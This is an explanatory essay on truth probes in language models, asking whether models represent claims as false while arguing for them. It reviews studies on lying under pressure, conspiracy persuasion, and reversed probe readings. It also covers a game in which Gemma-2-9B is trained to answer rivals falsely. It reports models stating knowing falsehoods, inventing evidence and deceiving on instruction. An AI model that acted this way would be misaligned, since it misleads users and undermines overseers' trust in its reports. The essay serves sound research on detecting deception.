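# Internal truth representations in language models while they argue for false claims

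## What it would mean to argue for a claim while representing it as false

A large language model writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. It can argue persuasively for almost any claim, including one it calls false when asked directly. As it writes, it also computes many internal numbers, and since 2023 researchers have reported that they can tell from such numbers whether a statement is true. This raises the question of whether a model still represents a claim as false while arguing for it. If it does, its argument might be a lie, or the model might at least care more about the truth than some philosophers think.

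Suppose a user asks a model to persuade readers that sound travels through empty space. The claim is false because sound needs matter to travel through, and a vacuum has none. *BaRDa* (2023), a dataset for testing models' beliefs and reasoning, includes this simple inference. A capable model answers no when asked in a fresh conversation whether sound can cross a vacuum, but when instructed to persuade, the same model may well write a fluent page arguing that it can. It might cite the "sounds" of planets that space agencies publish without mentioning that engineers made them by turning radio signals into audio. It might also invent an experiment.

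Persuasion researchers often make requests like this. The prompt template in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tells a model to make users believe a given statement and to "persuade as if your life depends on it". *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler task, in which one part of a simple fact is replaced with something false and the persuader is scored by how often a second model accepts the false version.

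In the sound example, the reader sees only the finished page and knows nothing of the request behind it. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of whether models lie under pressure, left out prompts such as an order to say that the Moon is made of cheese, because silly or openly fictional settings may not trigger genuine deceit. A page about sound in space that a teacher requests for a spot-the-mistake exercise belongs in the same category as the Moon prompt, but the same page shown to an unsuspecting stranger does not.

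### Error, indifference or deception

At least three explanations would fit the page. The first is error, in which the model takes the claim to be true, at least while it writes, and argues as an honest but mistaken person would. The second is indifference, in which the model argues for that side because it was prompted to, and what it writes does not depend on whether sound crosses a vacuum. The third is knowing deception, in which the model takes the claim to be false and tries to make the reader believe it anyway. "Takes" and "tries" come from human psychology, and philosophers dispute whether such words fit a language model. Here they refer to whatever internal states play the corresponding role, if any do.

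If the model answers the plain question correctly, its false claim is less likely to be an error, though this is weaker evidence than it seems. Ren and colleagues treat the answer as the model's belief only if it is stable. They ask about the same fact three times with no pressure to lie, add two indirect questions when the matter is yes-or-no, and record "no belief" when the answers conflict. They count a wrong stable answer as inaccuracy, and a contradiction of the stable answer under pressure as a lie. Their results also suggest that error becomes a weaker explanation as models grow. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60).

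In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) prefer a narrower target, the knowing falsehood, which is a statement the model believes is false, whatever it intends by making it. They accept three grounds for attributing the belief: the conversation contains clear evidence of the fact, the model gives the true answer once the pressure to say otherwise is gone, or its training required it to learn the fact. The fact that sound cannot travel through a vacuum easily meets the last two conditions, so it is a convenient example.

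Both of those grounds infer what the model believes while writing the page from either a neutral conversation or the training data. But the model could answer correctly in a neutral conversation and compute something quite different several paragraphs into arguing the opposite. Ren and colleagues guard against one version of this problem by avoiding prompts that cite new evidence, since these might change the model's belief instead of tempting it to lie. An order to argue that sound crosses a vacuum cites no evidence, but the model's own growing argument might have a similar effect. This is why researchers are interested in examining the model's internal representations as it writes.

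### Activations, probes and approval training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token passes through a series of processing stages called layers, and at every layer the model computes a long list of numbers for it, called activations. Training shapes the activations so that the model predicts the next token well. Any information they encode is there because it helped with that prediction, not because an engineer assigned meanings to the numbers.

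A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one property from a model's activations. To build a truth probe, a researcher runs statements with known truth values through the model, records the activations, and trains the classifier to separate true statements from false ones. The most widely studied kind, the linear probe, takes the activations at one layer and one token, multiplies each number by a weight, and turns the sum into a probability. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations contain a truth signal, which is information that can be used to predict whether a claim is true, whether or not the model uses it. For the page about sound, a researcher would record the activations as the model writes its claim and check whether the probe still classifies the claim as false.

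The models that people chat with have usually also gone through approval training, in which people rate answers and the model is trained to produce answers that rate highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rating measures the rater's impression of an answer, which can differ from its accuracy. *The Polite Liar* (2025) concludes from this that a system rewarded without regard to truth is already bullshitting. On that definition, no probe result could make a difference, because bullshit depends on how the text is produced. But the reward alone does not show what the trained model does. Raters often prefer true answers, so a model might earn its ratings by keeping close track of the truth. It might also keep track of the truth but depart from it wherever a pleasing falsehood rates higher.

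### Two kinds of indifference

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues in *On Bullshit* that the mark of bullshit is indifference to truth. A liar needs a view of the truth to lead someone away from it, whereas what a bullshitter says does not depend on how things are. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) applies this description to language models.

In *Rethinking Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2024) characterizes manipulation by indifference to reasons. A manipulator chooses a means of influence because it works, not because it would reveal reasons to the other person. On this view, even a sound argument can be manipulative.

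Indifference to truth and indifference to reasons are different charges. Suppose a competent liar knows that sound cannot cross a vacuum and picks the most effective falsehoods to convince a friend that it can. The liar keeps close track of the truth but makes no attempt to show the friend a real reason for anything. So evidence that a model is not indifferent to truth could still leave open whether it is indifferent to reasons.

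### The argument from equal skill

The usual argument that models are indifferent to the truth starts from their performance. If a model argues just as well for false positions as for true ones, the truth seems to make no difference to what it does. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest quantitative evidence. In the study, models argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about; fact-checking rated 91% of these theories false. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference between the size of the increase and the size of the decrease was not statistically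 significant for either version.

Models don't always argue equally well for right and wrong answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, assigned models the right or the wrong answer to questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. In the trials that allow a fair comparison, models persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with them when the assigned answer was right and 71% when it was wrong. The advantage of arguing for the right answer was roughly 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their own answer and 17 points among people who were 90% confident.

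Models also abandoned their side in 8.0% of the conversations where it was false, compared with one of 1,467 where it was true. Nearly half of these cases came from a single puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The wrong answer to that puzzle is hard to defend without contradicting oneself, so these cases may reflect the difficulty of the position more than any stored knowledge. But in 14 of 119 cases the model corrected a person who already agreed with it, which would be odd if it were indifferent to the truth. GPT-5 never abandoned its side in 702 conversations, partly because Jones and colleagues used it only in their last experiment, after removing the most troublesome puzzles.

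Suppose a model did argue both sides equally well. It still would not follow that it was indifferent. Jones and colleagues also assigned sides to human persuaders, regardless of what those people thought. On final trials the humans succeeded 50% of the time when they argued for the answer they had given themselves and 48% of the time when they argued against it. Nobody would infer that they had no view of the matter. (Their views may have left some trace: they did worst, at 26%, when they had to push a false answer after getting the question right.)

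The same difficulty affects the most direct measure of indifference available. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) correlate the probability a model gives to a statement with whether the model asserts it. A correlation near +1 means that the model's assertions match its beliefs, even if those beliefs are mistaken. Near −1, its assertions systematically contradict its beliefs, and near 0 the two are independent, which Liang and colleagues interpret as indifference. But if a model is told to write one page for and one page against each of a hundred claims, the correlation is zero by construction, because the sides were assigned. It would be zero even if half the pages were deliberate lies. The measure makes sense when a model is free to choose what to assert, but when the side is assigned, any dependence on the truth has to show up in how the model argues.

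The experiment with GPT-5 gives some evidence of this. The model made false statements in 96% of the conversations where it argued for the false side and in 4.8% of those where it argued for the true side. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is hard to support a false conclusion without making false statements. Costello and colleagues provide stronger evidence. When they told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the share of clearly false claims in its case for the conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. The model could evidently tell which claims were true well enough to act on the difference, but this result doesn't show whether it draws that distinction when nobody asks it to.

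Other models differed widely when they were permitted to invent evidence. False claims made up 3.6% of GPT-5.2's output on the conspiracy side (it mostly declined to take that side), 40.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's, 82.1% of Grok 4's and 88.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Because the models are broadly similar in ability, the spread more likely comes from how each one uses its information about chemtrails than from differences in that information.

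### From a truth signal to a verdict

Internal truth signals are offered as a reply to the charge that language models are indifferent to truth. If a probe still scores "sound travels through empty space" as false while the model argues for it, then the model seems to represent the claim as false and assert it anyway. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) describes early results in which probes tended to be more accurate than the models' own outputs, which led some researchers to conclude that models "lie". The paper finds three ways in which a probe and an output can disagree, only one of which is deception.

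Getting from a probe reading to knowing deception takes four links, and each can fail separately.

1. A truth signal exists. The activations have to carry information about truth itself, and not only about something that usually accompanies it, such as how often people repeat a statement. Otherwise the probe says nothing about what the model takes to be true.

2. The signal survives the arguing. A clean reading on a plain question about sound does not establish the reading in the third paragraph of a case for the opposite. If the signal flips or fades there, error becomes a live explanation again, and so does indifference.

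3. The signal affects the argument. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, report a requirement from recent philosophical work: an internal state that carries information counts as a belief only if the system uses it, so that it drives behaviour in a way that fits its content. A signal that a probe can read and the model ignores is compatible with complete indifference.

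4. The further conditions for deception hold. On the standard philosophical view that Williams and colleagues describe, to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally. A model could state a knowing falsehood in a role-play, or because the prompt demanded it, without any aim concerning what the reader ends up believing. Ren and colleagues build the intent to mislead into their scenarios and do not check for it separately, while Hollinsworth and colleagues set intent aside altogether.

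A model can also deceive people using only true statements, which is called paltering. Costello and colleagues suspect that paltering explains why GPT-4o still somewhat increased belief in conspiracy theories when it was instructed to be accurate. Without special instructions, models seem to palter rarely. Jones and colleagues found misleading statements without any false ones in only 1.4% of conversations, although their raters often disagreed about what counted as misleading. A page that mentioned only the published "sounds" of planets and let the reader draw the conclusion might contain no sentence that a truth probe would mark as false.

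## How a model's representation of truth is measured

Before researchers can use a probe to check a claim within a persuasive text, they have to train it on simple labelled statements and test it on statements about other subjects. Their choices in training and testing affect what the probe can show.

### From labelled statements to a probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built their statements from templates about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means in English, and which of two numbers is larger. They kept the facts simple because a true-or-false label is only useful if the model probably knows the fact. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example of "The city of Bissau is in Congo". This is false, but if a model never came across Bissau in training, the label doesn't describe anything inside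 the model.

Researchers must next choose which activations to use. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers and computes 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, or more than a million for a ten-token sentence. Such models pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the activations at the end of a sentence can reflect all of it. Most researchers therefore use the activations at the final full stop.

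Marks and Tegmark used an experiment to choose which activations to read. They gave a model a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then asked it to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada". One token and one layer at a time, they replaced the model's activations with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. If a replacement pushed the model towards TRUE, those activations mattered to its answer. In LLaMA-2-13B, an older Meta model, one group of influential activations was at the end of the statement and its full stop, so they took their readings there, at layer 15.

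The best layer to probe depends on the kind of statement. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer. The truth of simple statements about cities became readable in the early to middle layers, but the truth of sums and of statements that require counting items in a list became readable much later.

The simplest way to fit a probe is to take a difference of means. If μ⁺ is the average activation over the true statements and μ⁻ the average over the false ones, the truth direction is

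θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

To score a new statement, the researcher subtracts the overall average from its activations and takes a weighted sum of the result, using the numbers in θ as the probe's weights. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts this sum to a score between 0 and 1. Logistic regression uses the same formula, σ(w·x), where x is the centred activation, but it finds the weights w by adjusting them repeatedly until true statements score as high and false ones as low as possible.

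Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. Suppose the activations also vary with another feature, such as topic, whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression will tilt its weights away from the truth direction to cancel the interference, which can help it classify the statements. The difference of means does not tilt in this way, provided that true and false statements cover the same topics.

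Neither score is the model's own degree of confidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a score of 0.5 might mean that the model is unsure, or only that the probe cannot classify the statement.

### Scoring a probe with AUROC

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks true statements above false ones. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false statements scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a true and a false statement (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

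A high AUROC does not guarantee correct labels. With a cut-off at 0.5, this probe labels three of the five statements correctly. If every score were halved, the AUROC would stay the same, but the probe would label all five statements false. This matters for the page about sound because a single claim can't be ranked against others, so someone has to choose a cut-off to label it. A cut-off chosen using plain statements may be wrong for the third paragraph of an argument.

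An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates true from false almost perfectly but with the labels swapped, which anyone who knew about the swap could correct. At an AUROC of 0.5, by contrast, the scores provide no usable ranking.

### Why "not" can reverse a probe

Poulis and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0 in an ordinary setting. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onward in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were almost perfect on the kind of statement they were trained on. Between layers 4 and 10, however, they almost always scored false negated statements as more likely to be true than true ones.

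Bürger and colleagues had proposed an explanation in 2024, in which truth involves two directions:

activation = mean + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G separates true statements from false ones whether or not they are negated. The direction t_P also separates them, but the two groups switch sides when the statements contain "not". The product τ·p is the truth value the statement would have with any "not" removed.

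Close association, a possibility Marks and Tegmark suggest, would behave like t_P. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated even in the false sentence "Paris is not in France".

A small example shows how the reversal happens. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, the mean activation is (0, 0), t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements subtracts the mean for false statements, (−1, −2), from the mean for true statements, (1, 2). The result points along (1, 2), the direction used as the probe in the table.

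| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound travels through water | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Sound travels through empty space | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Sound does not travel through empty space | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Sound does not travel through water | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. In general, its score for a true negated statement is the squared length of t_G minus the squared length of t_P, which here is 1 − 4 = −3. The probe therefore misclassifies negated statements whenever t_P is longer than t_G. If the lengths are equal, all negated statements score zero. This result depends only on the lengths of the two directions, which are at right angles here to keep the arithmetic simple.

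Testing the probe on all four statements at once would give an AUROC of 0.75, which looks respectable even though the probe fails completely on half of them. Training on both kinds of statement fixes this. The average true statement is then (1, 0) and the average false one (−1, 0), so the probe recovers t_G.

The measurements of Poulis and colleagues fit this account. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in activations and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for roughly a third. By the middle layers t_G was dominant, and probes trained on affirmative statements worked on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction description applies to a passing stage in the model's processing. A probe that reverses on negated statements was therefore reading too early a layer or trained on too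 narrow a set of statements, and its reversal is little evidence about whether the model represents truth at all. Reversals also occur when researchers instruct a model to answer falsely, and those need a separate explanation.

### Early evidence that the direction does something

In 2023, researchers had not yet settled whether truth directions carried over to new subjects or had any effect on the model. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on statements that one number was larger or smaller than another, then tested them on statements about Spanish vocabulary. The probes were more than 95% accurate in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2.

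A probe could separate true statements from false ones by detecting plausible text, since "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" is both true and likely. Negated statements help rule this out. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though that makes the statement false. Across the negated city statements, truth and probability were negatively correlated (−0.63). Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings, and these probes did worse than chance on data where truth and probability diverge.

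They then added each direction to the model's activations at the end of a false statement and asked the model to label the statement TRUE or FALSE. They scaled each direction so that adding it would turn an average false statement into an average true one. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled the false statement TRUE as confidently as it labelled true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction from affirmative and negated city statements scored 0.85 when added to false statements and 0.97 when subtracted from true ones. The logistic regression direction from the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate as classifiers. The gap was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model.

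A control complicates this result, because the direction from nonfactual text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13-billion-parameter model even though it predicted truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark had no firm explanation, but they ran the interventions on Spanish vocabulary, where truth and probability were almost perfectly correlated (0.95). The interventions therefore show that something along these directions influences whether the model labels a statement TRUE or FALSE, and the tests on negated statements are better evidence that it is truth. The interventions don't show whether it also influences a written argument.

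### Statements that are neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that such probes force every statement into one of two classes. They tested 16 open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters on true statements, false statements, and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The models could not have learned anything about Staakess, yet two-way probes often labelled such statements true or false with confidence, including probes that could abstain.

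Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's alternative to two-way probes combines three classifiers, one each for true, false and neither, and examines every token instead of relying on the full stop. It was more accurate than the two-way probes and generalized better to new subjects. Its "true" and "false" directions were far from exact opposites, which they take as evidence that truth and falsehood are not two ends of one line. The design may explain some of this, because the true and false classifiers must each also separate their own class from the invented statements. If those statements occupy a region of their own, the two directions will not be exact opposites.

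The third class matters for persuasion because persuasive text contains a lot of invented detail. If the page about sound cites a made-up experiment, the model may have no information for or against it, but a two-way probe would still label it true or false.

How unfamiliar statements are labelled also affects where a probe draws the boundary between true statements and everything else. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to separate the two, then relabelled some of the statements that were neither true nor false as true and trained it again. When the relabelled statements contained invented names, 4.8% of the probe's classifications flipped for city locations, 12.2% for medical uses of drugs and 40.6% for word definitions. When they were well-known fictional statements, such as ones about Gotham City, no more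 than 8.2% flipped in any domain.

The activations were identical before and after, so the flips did not reflect a change in the models' representations. They occurred because many activations lie near the probe's boundary between true and untrue statements. The activations for invented cities lay close to those for real ones, while the fictional cities formed a distant cluster. How the researcher labels the unclear cases therefore heavily affects a probe's classification of a rare word's definition but hardly affects its classification of the location of Paris.

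### Finding out what a model believes without activations

A researcher can also ask the model directly, repeatedly and without pressure, as Ren and colleagues do. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked a model each multiple-choice question ten times in a neutral setting and kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. They then added a hint that pushed the model towards a different answer, so they could compare its answers with and without pressure.

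Answer probabilities give a finer measure. Before a model answers, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives "yes" 0.06 and "no" 0.54, with the rest spread over other tokens, its relative probability for "yes" is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.54), or 10%. For longer answers, a researcher can sample many responses and count how often each answer appears. Both methods are sensitive to wording, and models can favour one label regardless of the statement. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad asked Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, to classify statements, it chose "false" far too often.

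Neutral questioning shows what a model says without pressure, but attributing the same belief to it under pressure requires a further rule. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute a belief on any one of three grounds. The first is evidence in context, which can appear anywhere before the response, such as in a tool's output or the model's own written reasoning. The second is neutral elicitation, which must remove the pressure with the smallest possible change to the conversation and leave no other incentive in its place. The third is training-instilled belief, which covers facts the model had to absorb to predict its training text well.

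The smallest-change rule is stricter than starting a new conversation. For the page about sound, it would mean deleting only the instruction to persuade. Under the training criterion, any competent model counts as believing a well-known fact, so the same labels can be used for many models.

None of these grounds is certain. A model might overlook a tool's output, or learn less from its training than the designers intended. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect the latter happened with one model they studied. Its makers had trained it to pursue a hidden goal, but it may not have believed it had one. Their definition also sensibly counts a true statement as a knowing falsehood if the model believes the statement is false.

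### Do probes only read the answer the model favours?

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that probes for correctness read the model's answer probabilities. They add up the probabilities of all responses that lead to the same answer and treat the total as the model's preference for that answer. The correct answer is usually also the preferred one, so a probe trained on correctness could be tracking either.

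To separate the two, Yu and colleagues trained some probes on questions where the model preferred the correct answer and others on questions where it preferred a wrong one. They labeled the correct answer as positive in both cases. Their baseline was to pick the answer whose text had the highest average probability under the model. On the same new questions, the first group of probes did better than this baseline and the second group did worse, in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the one the model preferred. On a set of science exam questions, such a probe for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline.

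Answer preference is a stronger challenge than text plausibility. "Paris is not in France" may be a likely string of words, but a model asked whether it is true would still favour "no". Marks and Tegmark's controls therefore do not rule out answer preference.

The finding does not necessarily count against probes as measures of belief. A model that prefers a wrong answer may well believe it, and labels that contradict that belief would mistrain even a probe that reads belief. A probe that reads the answer the model would give to a neutral question measures something close to elicited belief, whereas one that reads the answer the model is about to give in the current conversation will score the claim about sound as true as soon as the model starts to defend it. Yu and colleagues used questions for which these two answers are the same, so their results do not show which one the probes read.

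### Why questioning and probing can disagree

In early models, probes and questions often gave conflicting results, which suggests that they did not measure the same thing equally well. *Cognitive Dissonance* compared them in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two small models now only of historical interest. The largest gap was on a set of true and false assertions, where GPT-J's answers were 50% accurate and a probe of its activations was 71% accurate. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the gap was less than one percentage point.

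Only a minority of disagreements between the probe and the model's answers fit the pattern that earlier researchers had likened to deception, in which both are confident and the probe is right. This pattern was common only on the set of assertions, where the probe also made many mistakes. In other cases, the answer was confident and wrong while the probe was unsure, which the paper calls confabulation. Sometimes each method did better on different questions, and a weighted average of the two beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons.

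The comparison was also uneven, because the probe had learned from labelled examples and the model answered without any. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers beat the probe on two of the three datasets. So a gap between the probe and the model's answers can come from the probe's extra training. Deception becomes a serious explanation only when the two confidently disagree and the probe has been checked independently.

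### When a representation counts as a belief

In an early criticism of truth probes, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann added negated sentences to the test data of a well-known probe. Its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. Later work has largely fixed this problem for simple facts by training probes on both affirmative and negated sentences and choosing better layers.

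Their more general objection, which is harder to answer, is that a probe could be detecting a property that usually accompanies truth rather than truth itself. To train a probe, researchers need statements that everyone agrees on, and such statements are usually also easy to look up, widely believed and accepted by scientists. For example, the statement that sound cannot travel through a vacuum is true and also appears in physics textbooks, so a probe that classifies it correctly could be detecting either property. Marks and Tegmark concede that their data cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" either.

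Methods that don't use labels have the same problem. One such method looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to 1, as they should if the direction represents truth. But many other properties also meet this condition. For example, the probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and its opposite, "false or not commonly believed", also add up to 1.

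*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that a representation should meet to count as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and the paper argues that meeting only one is not enough.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know. The reason for this requirement is that true beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well. Current probes do well by this standard on simple facts.

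A probe's readings are coherent if they fit together logically and do not change with the phrasing. For example, a model that represents "sound crosses a vacuum" as false should represent its negation as true. Poulis and colleagues' probes are close to coherent in the middle layers for negations and for pairs of facts joined by "and".

Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across subjects, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the others but missed sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all five types and on lies of this kind did well on all of them. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on statements about two cities in a list barely beat chance on lists of five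 (AUROC 0.57), although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Just putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact produced a truth direction almost at right angles to the original one.

Herrmann and Levinstein allow that better tools could restore uniformity. If researchers had a theory of where to look for each kind of statement, a representation that appeared in different layers for different kinds could still qualify. This is reasonable, but it makes the standard easier to meet as the methods grow more flexible. If a probe succeeds after training on every domain, one classifier can fit them all, but the model might still track truth in several separate ways.

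Williams and colleagues also report the requirement of use, which is that the model rely on the representation when it produces its output. The natural test is to change the representation and see how the output changes, but the results are hard to interpret because a belief does not dictate a particular output. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model aiming to deceive would also do better with more true beliefs. If changing the representation of a fact left a model's argument just as false but made it clumsier, that could also be a sign that the model uses the representation.

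Some critics reject the search for truth representations in language models, arguing that a model only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Whether training on prediction has led models to track the truth is an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the answer may be no.

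Herrmann and Levinstein's standards apply to a model at a single moment. People's beliefs tend to persist unless they learn something new, and the two suggest that it may be reasonable to expect some stability from models within a conversation too. They leave the details open, partly because in 2024 nobody had good methods for tracking a model's beliefs over time.

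## Why a truth probe can give reversed readings when a model answers falsely

The simplest way to make a model contradict what it knows is to instruct it to answer falsely. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed models factual statements and asked for a one-word verdict, "True" or "False", under three different prompts. The honest prompt told the model that it was honest and should judge correctly, the neutral prompt told it only to judge, and the deceptive prompt told it that it was dishonest and should judge incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 97% of the time under the honest and neutral prompts and 10% of the time under the deceptive one. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct fell from 98% to 16%. Mistral-7B, however, still gave the right verdict 92% of the time under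 the deceptive prompt.

Long and colleagues then trained probes on Llama and Gemma to predict the verdict that the prompt called for, using the activations just before the model answered. This worked under all three prompts. The probes did little better than guessing in the first eight of Llama's 32 layers, but by layer 14 they were 78% accurate under the honest prompt, 82% under the neutral one and 79% under the deceptive one. At layer 21 of Gemma's 42, the figures were 83%, 85% and 84%. These results come from a probe that allows for negation, while plain logistic regression was 70% to 76% accurate at the same layers.

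Long and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to measure how the deceptive prompt changed the activations. This separate network breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama, the average features under the deceptive prompt moved sharply away from those under the honest prompt around layers 10 to 16, while the honest and neutral prompts stayed close together throughout. A few features were active almost exclusively under one instruction. But the averages pool true and false statements, so a feature that responds to the instruction to be dishonest would produce the same shift. The shift is therefore weak evidence that the representation of truth itself moved.

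Under the deceptive prompt, the requested answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts either one also predicts the other once its sign is flipped. Long and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the factual signal and switches its answer later in processing. The probes support the claim that the signal is kept, but Long and colleagues accept that they have not proved the later switch. They also trained a separate probe for each prompt, so the probes' accuracies don't show whether a single direction played the same role under all three prompts.

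Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, trained probes on LLaMA-2-70b-chat under honest prompts and tested them under prompts that told the model to lie. Many probes in the early-middle layers transferred well, with accuracies as high as 90%. After about layer 23, many had very low accuracies, down to about 10%. Guessing on a two-way question would give about 50%, so these probes were systematically wrong.

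Campbell and colleagues suggested that the reading reverses because the model first estimates the truth and then negates it. More recent work shows that the probe's training can produce the same reversal. A reversed reading therefore does not by itself establish that the model has hidden the truth, stopped representing it, or begun to represent the false answer as true. This matters for the page about sound, because a model that had lost track of the truth while writing could not have been deceiving anyone about it.

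### When the truth and the required answer share a label

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a small game in which the system prompt tells a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, as the setting of an "access flag". A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the setting. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes from trial to trial. In one matched pair of trials, the flag is 1, and L stands for 0 and K for 1.

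| | An ally asks | A rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter that expresses it | K | L |

Because the code changes, a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter comes next. But on ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so changing the code does not separate them.

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on ally trials, a natural choice because the model answers honestly there. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same on every ally trial, so training a probe to predict either one produces the same weights. Testing on more ally trials cannot show which one the probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Negation causes a similar problem, because training only on affirmative statements mixes truth with a signal that reverses when "not" appears.

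On rival trials the two interpretations make opposite predictions. The AUROC for truth counts the pairs in which a trial with true bit 1 outscores one with true bit 0. The AUROC for the prescribed answer uses the same scores but swaps the two groups, since every rival trial with true bit 1 has the prescribed answer 0. In any pair, the trial that scores higher counts as a success for one AUROC and a failure for the other, and a tie counts as half for each. Therefore, on rival trials,

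AUROC(truth) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1.

For example, suppose two rival trials with true bit 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and two with true bit 0 score 0.3 and 0.7. The trial with true bit 1 scores higher in only one of the four pairs (0.4 against 0.3), so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu confirmed the equation at 751 combinations of experiment and layer, but this only checked the code, since the arithmetic guarantees the result.

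When the prescribed answers are false, a good probe for the prescribed answer would produce an AUROC near 0 for truth. That score doesn't show whether the activations also represent the truth in some other direction.

### Opposite readings from the same activations

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on the game, rewarding honest answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it answered falsely on every rival trial. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials across three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs.

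The table compares this model with four others. The "instructed" models received an order to deceive rivals and no training on the game.

| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC, trained on ally trials | AUROC, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
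| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

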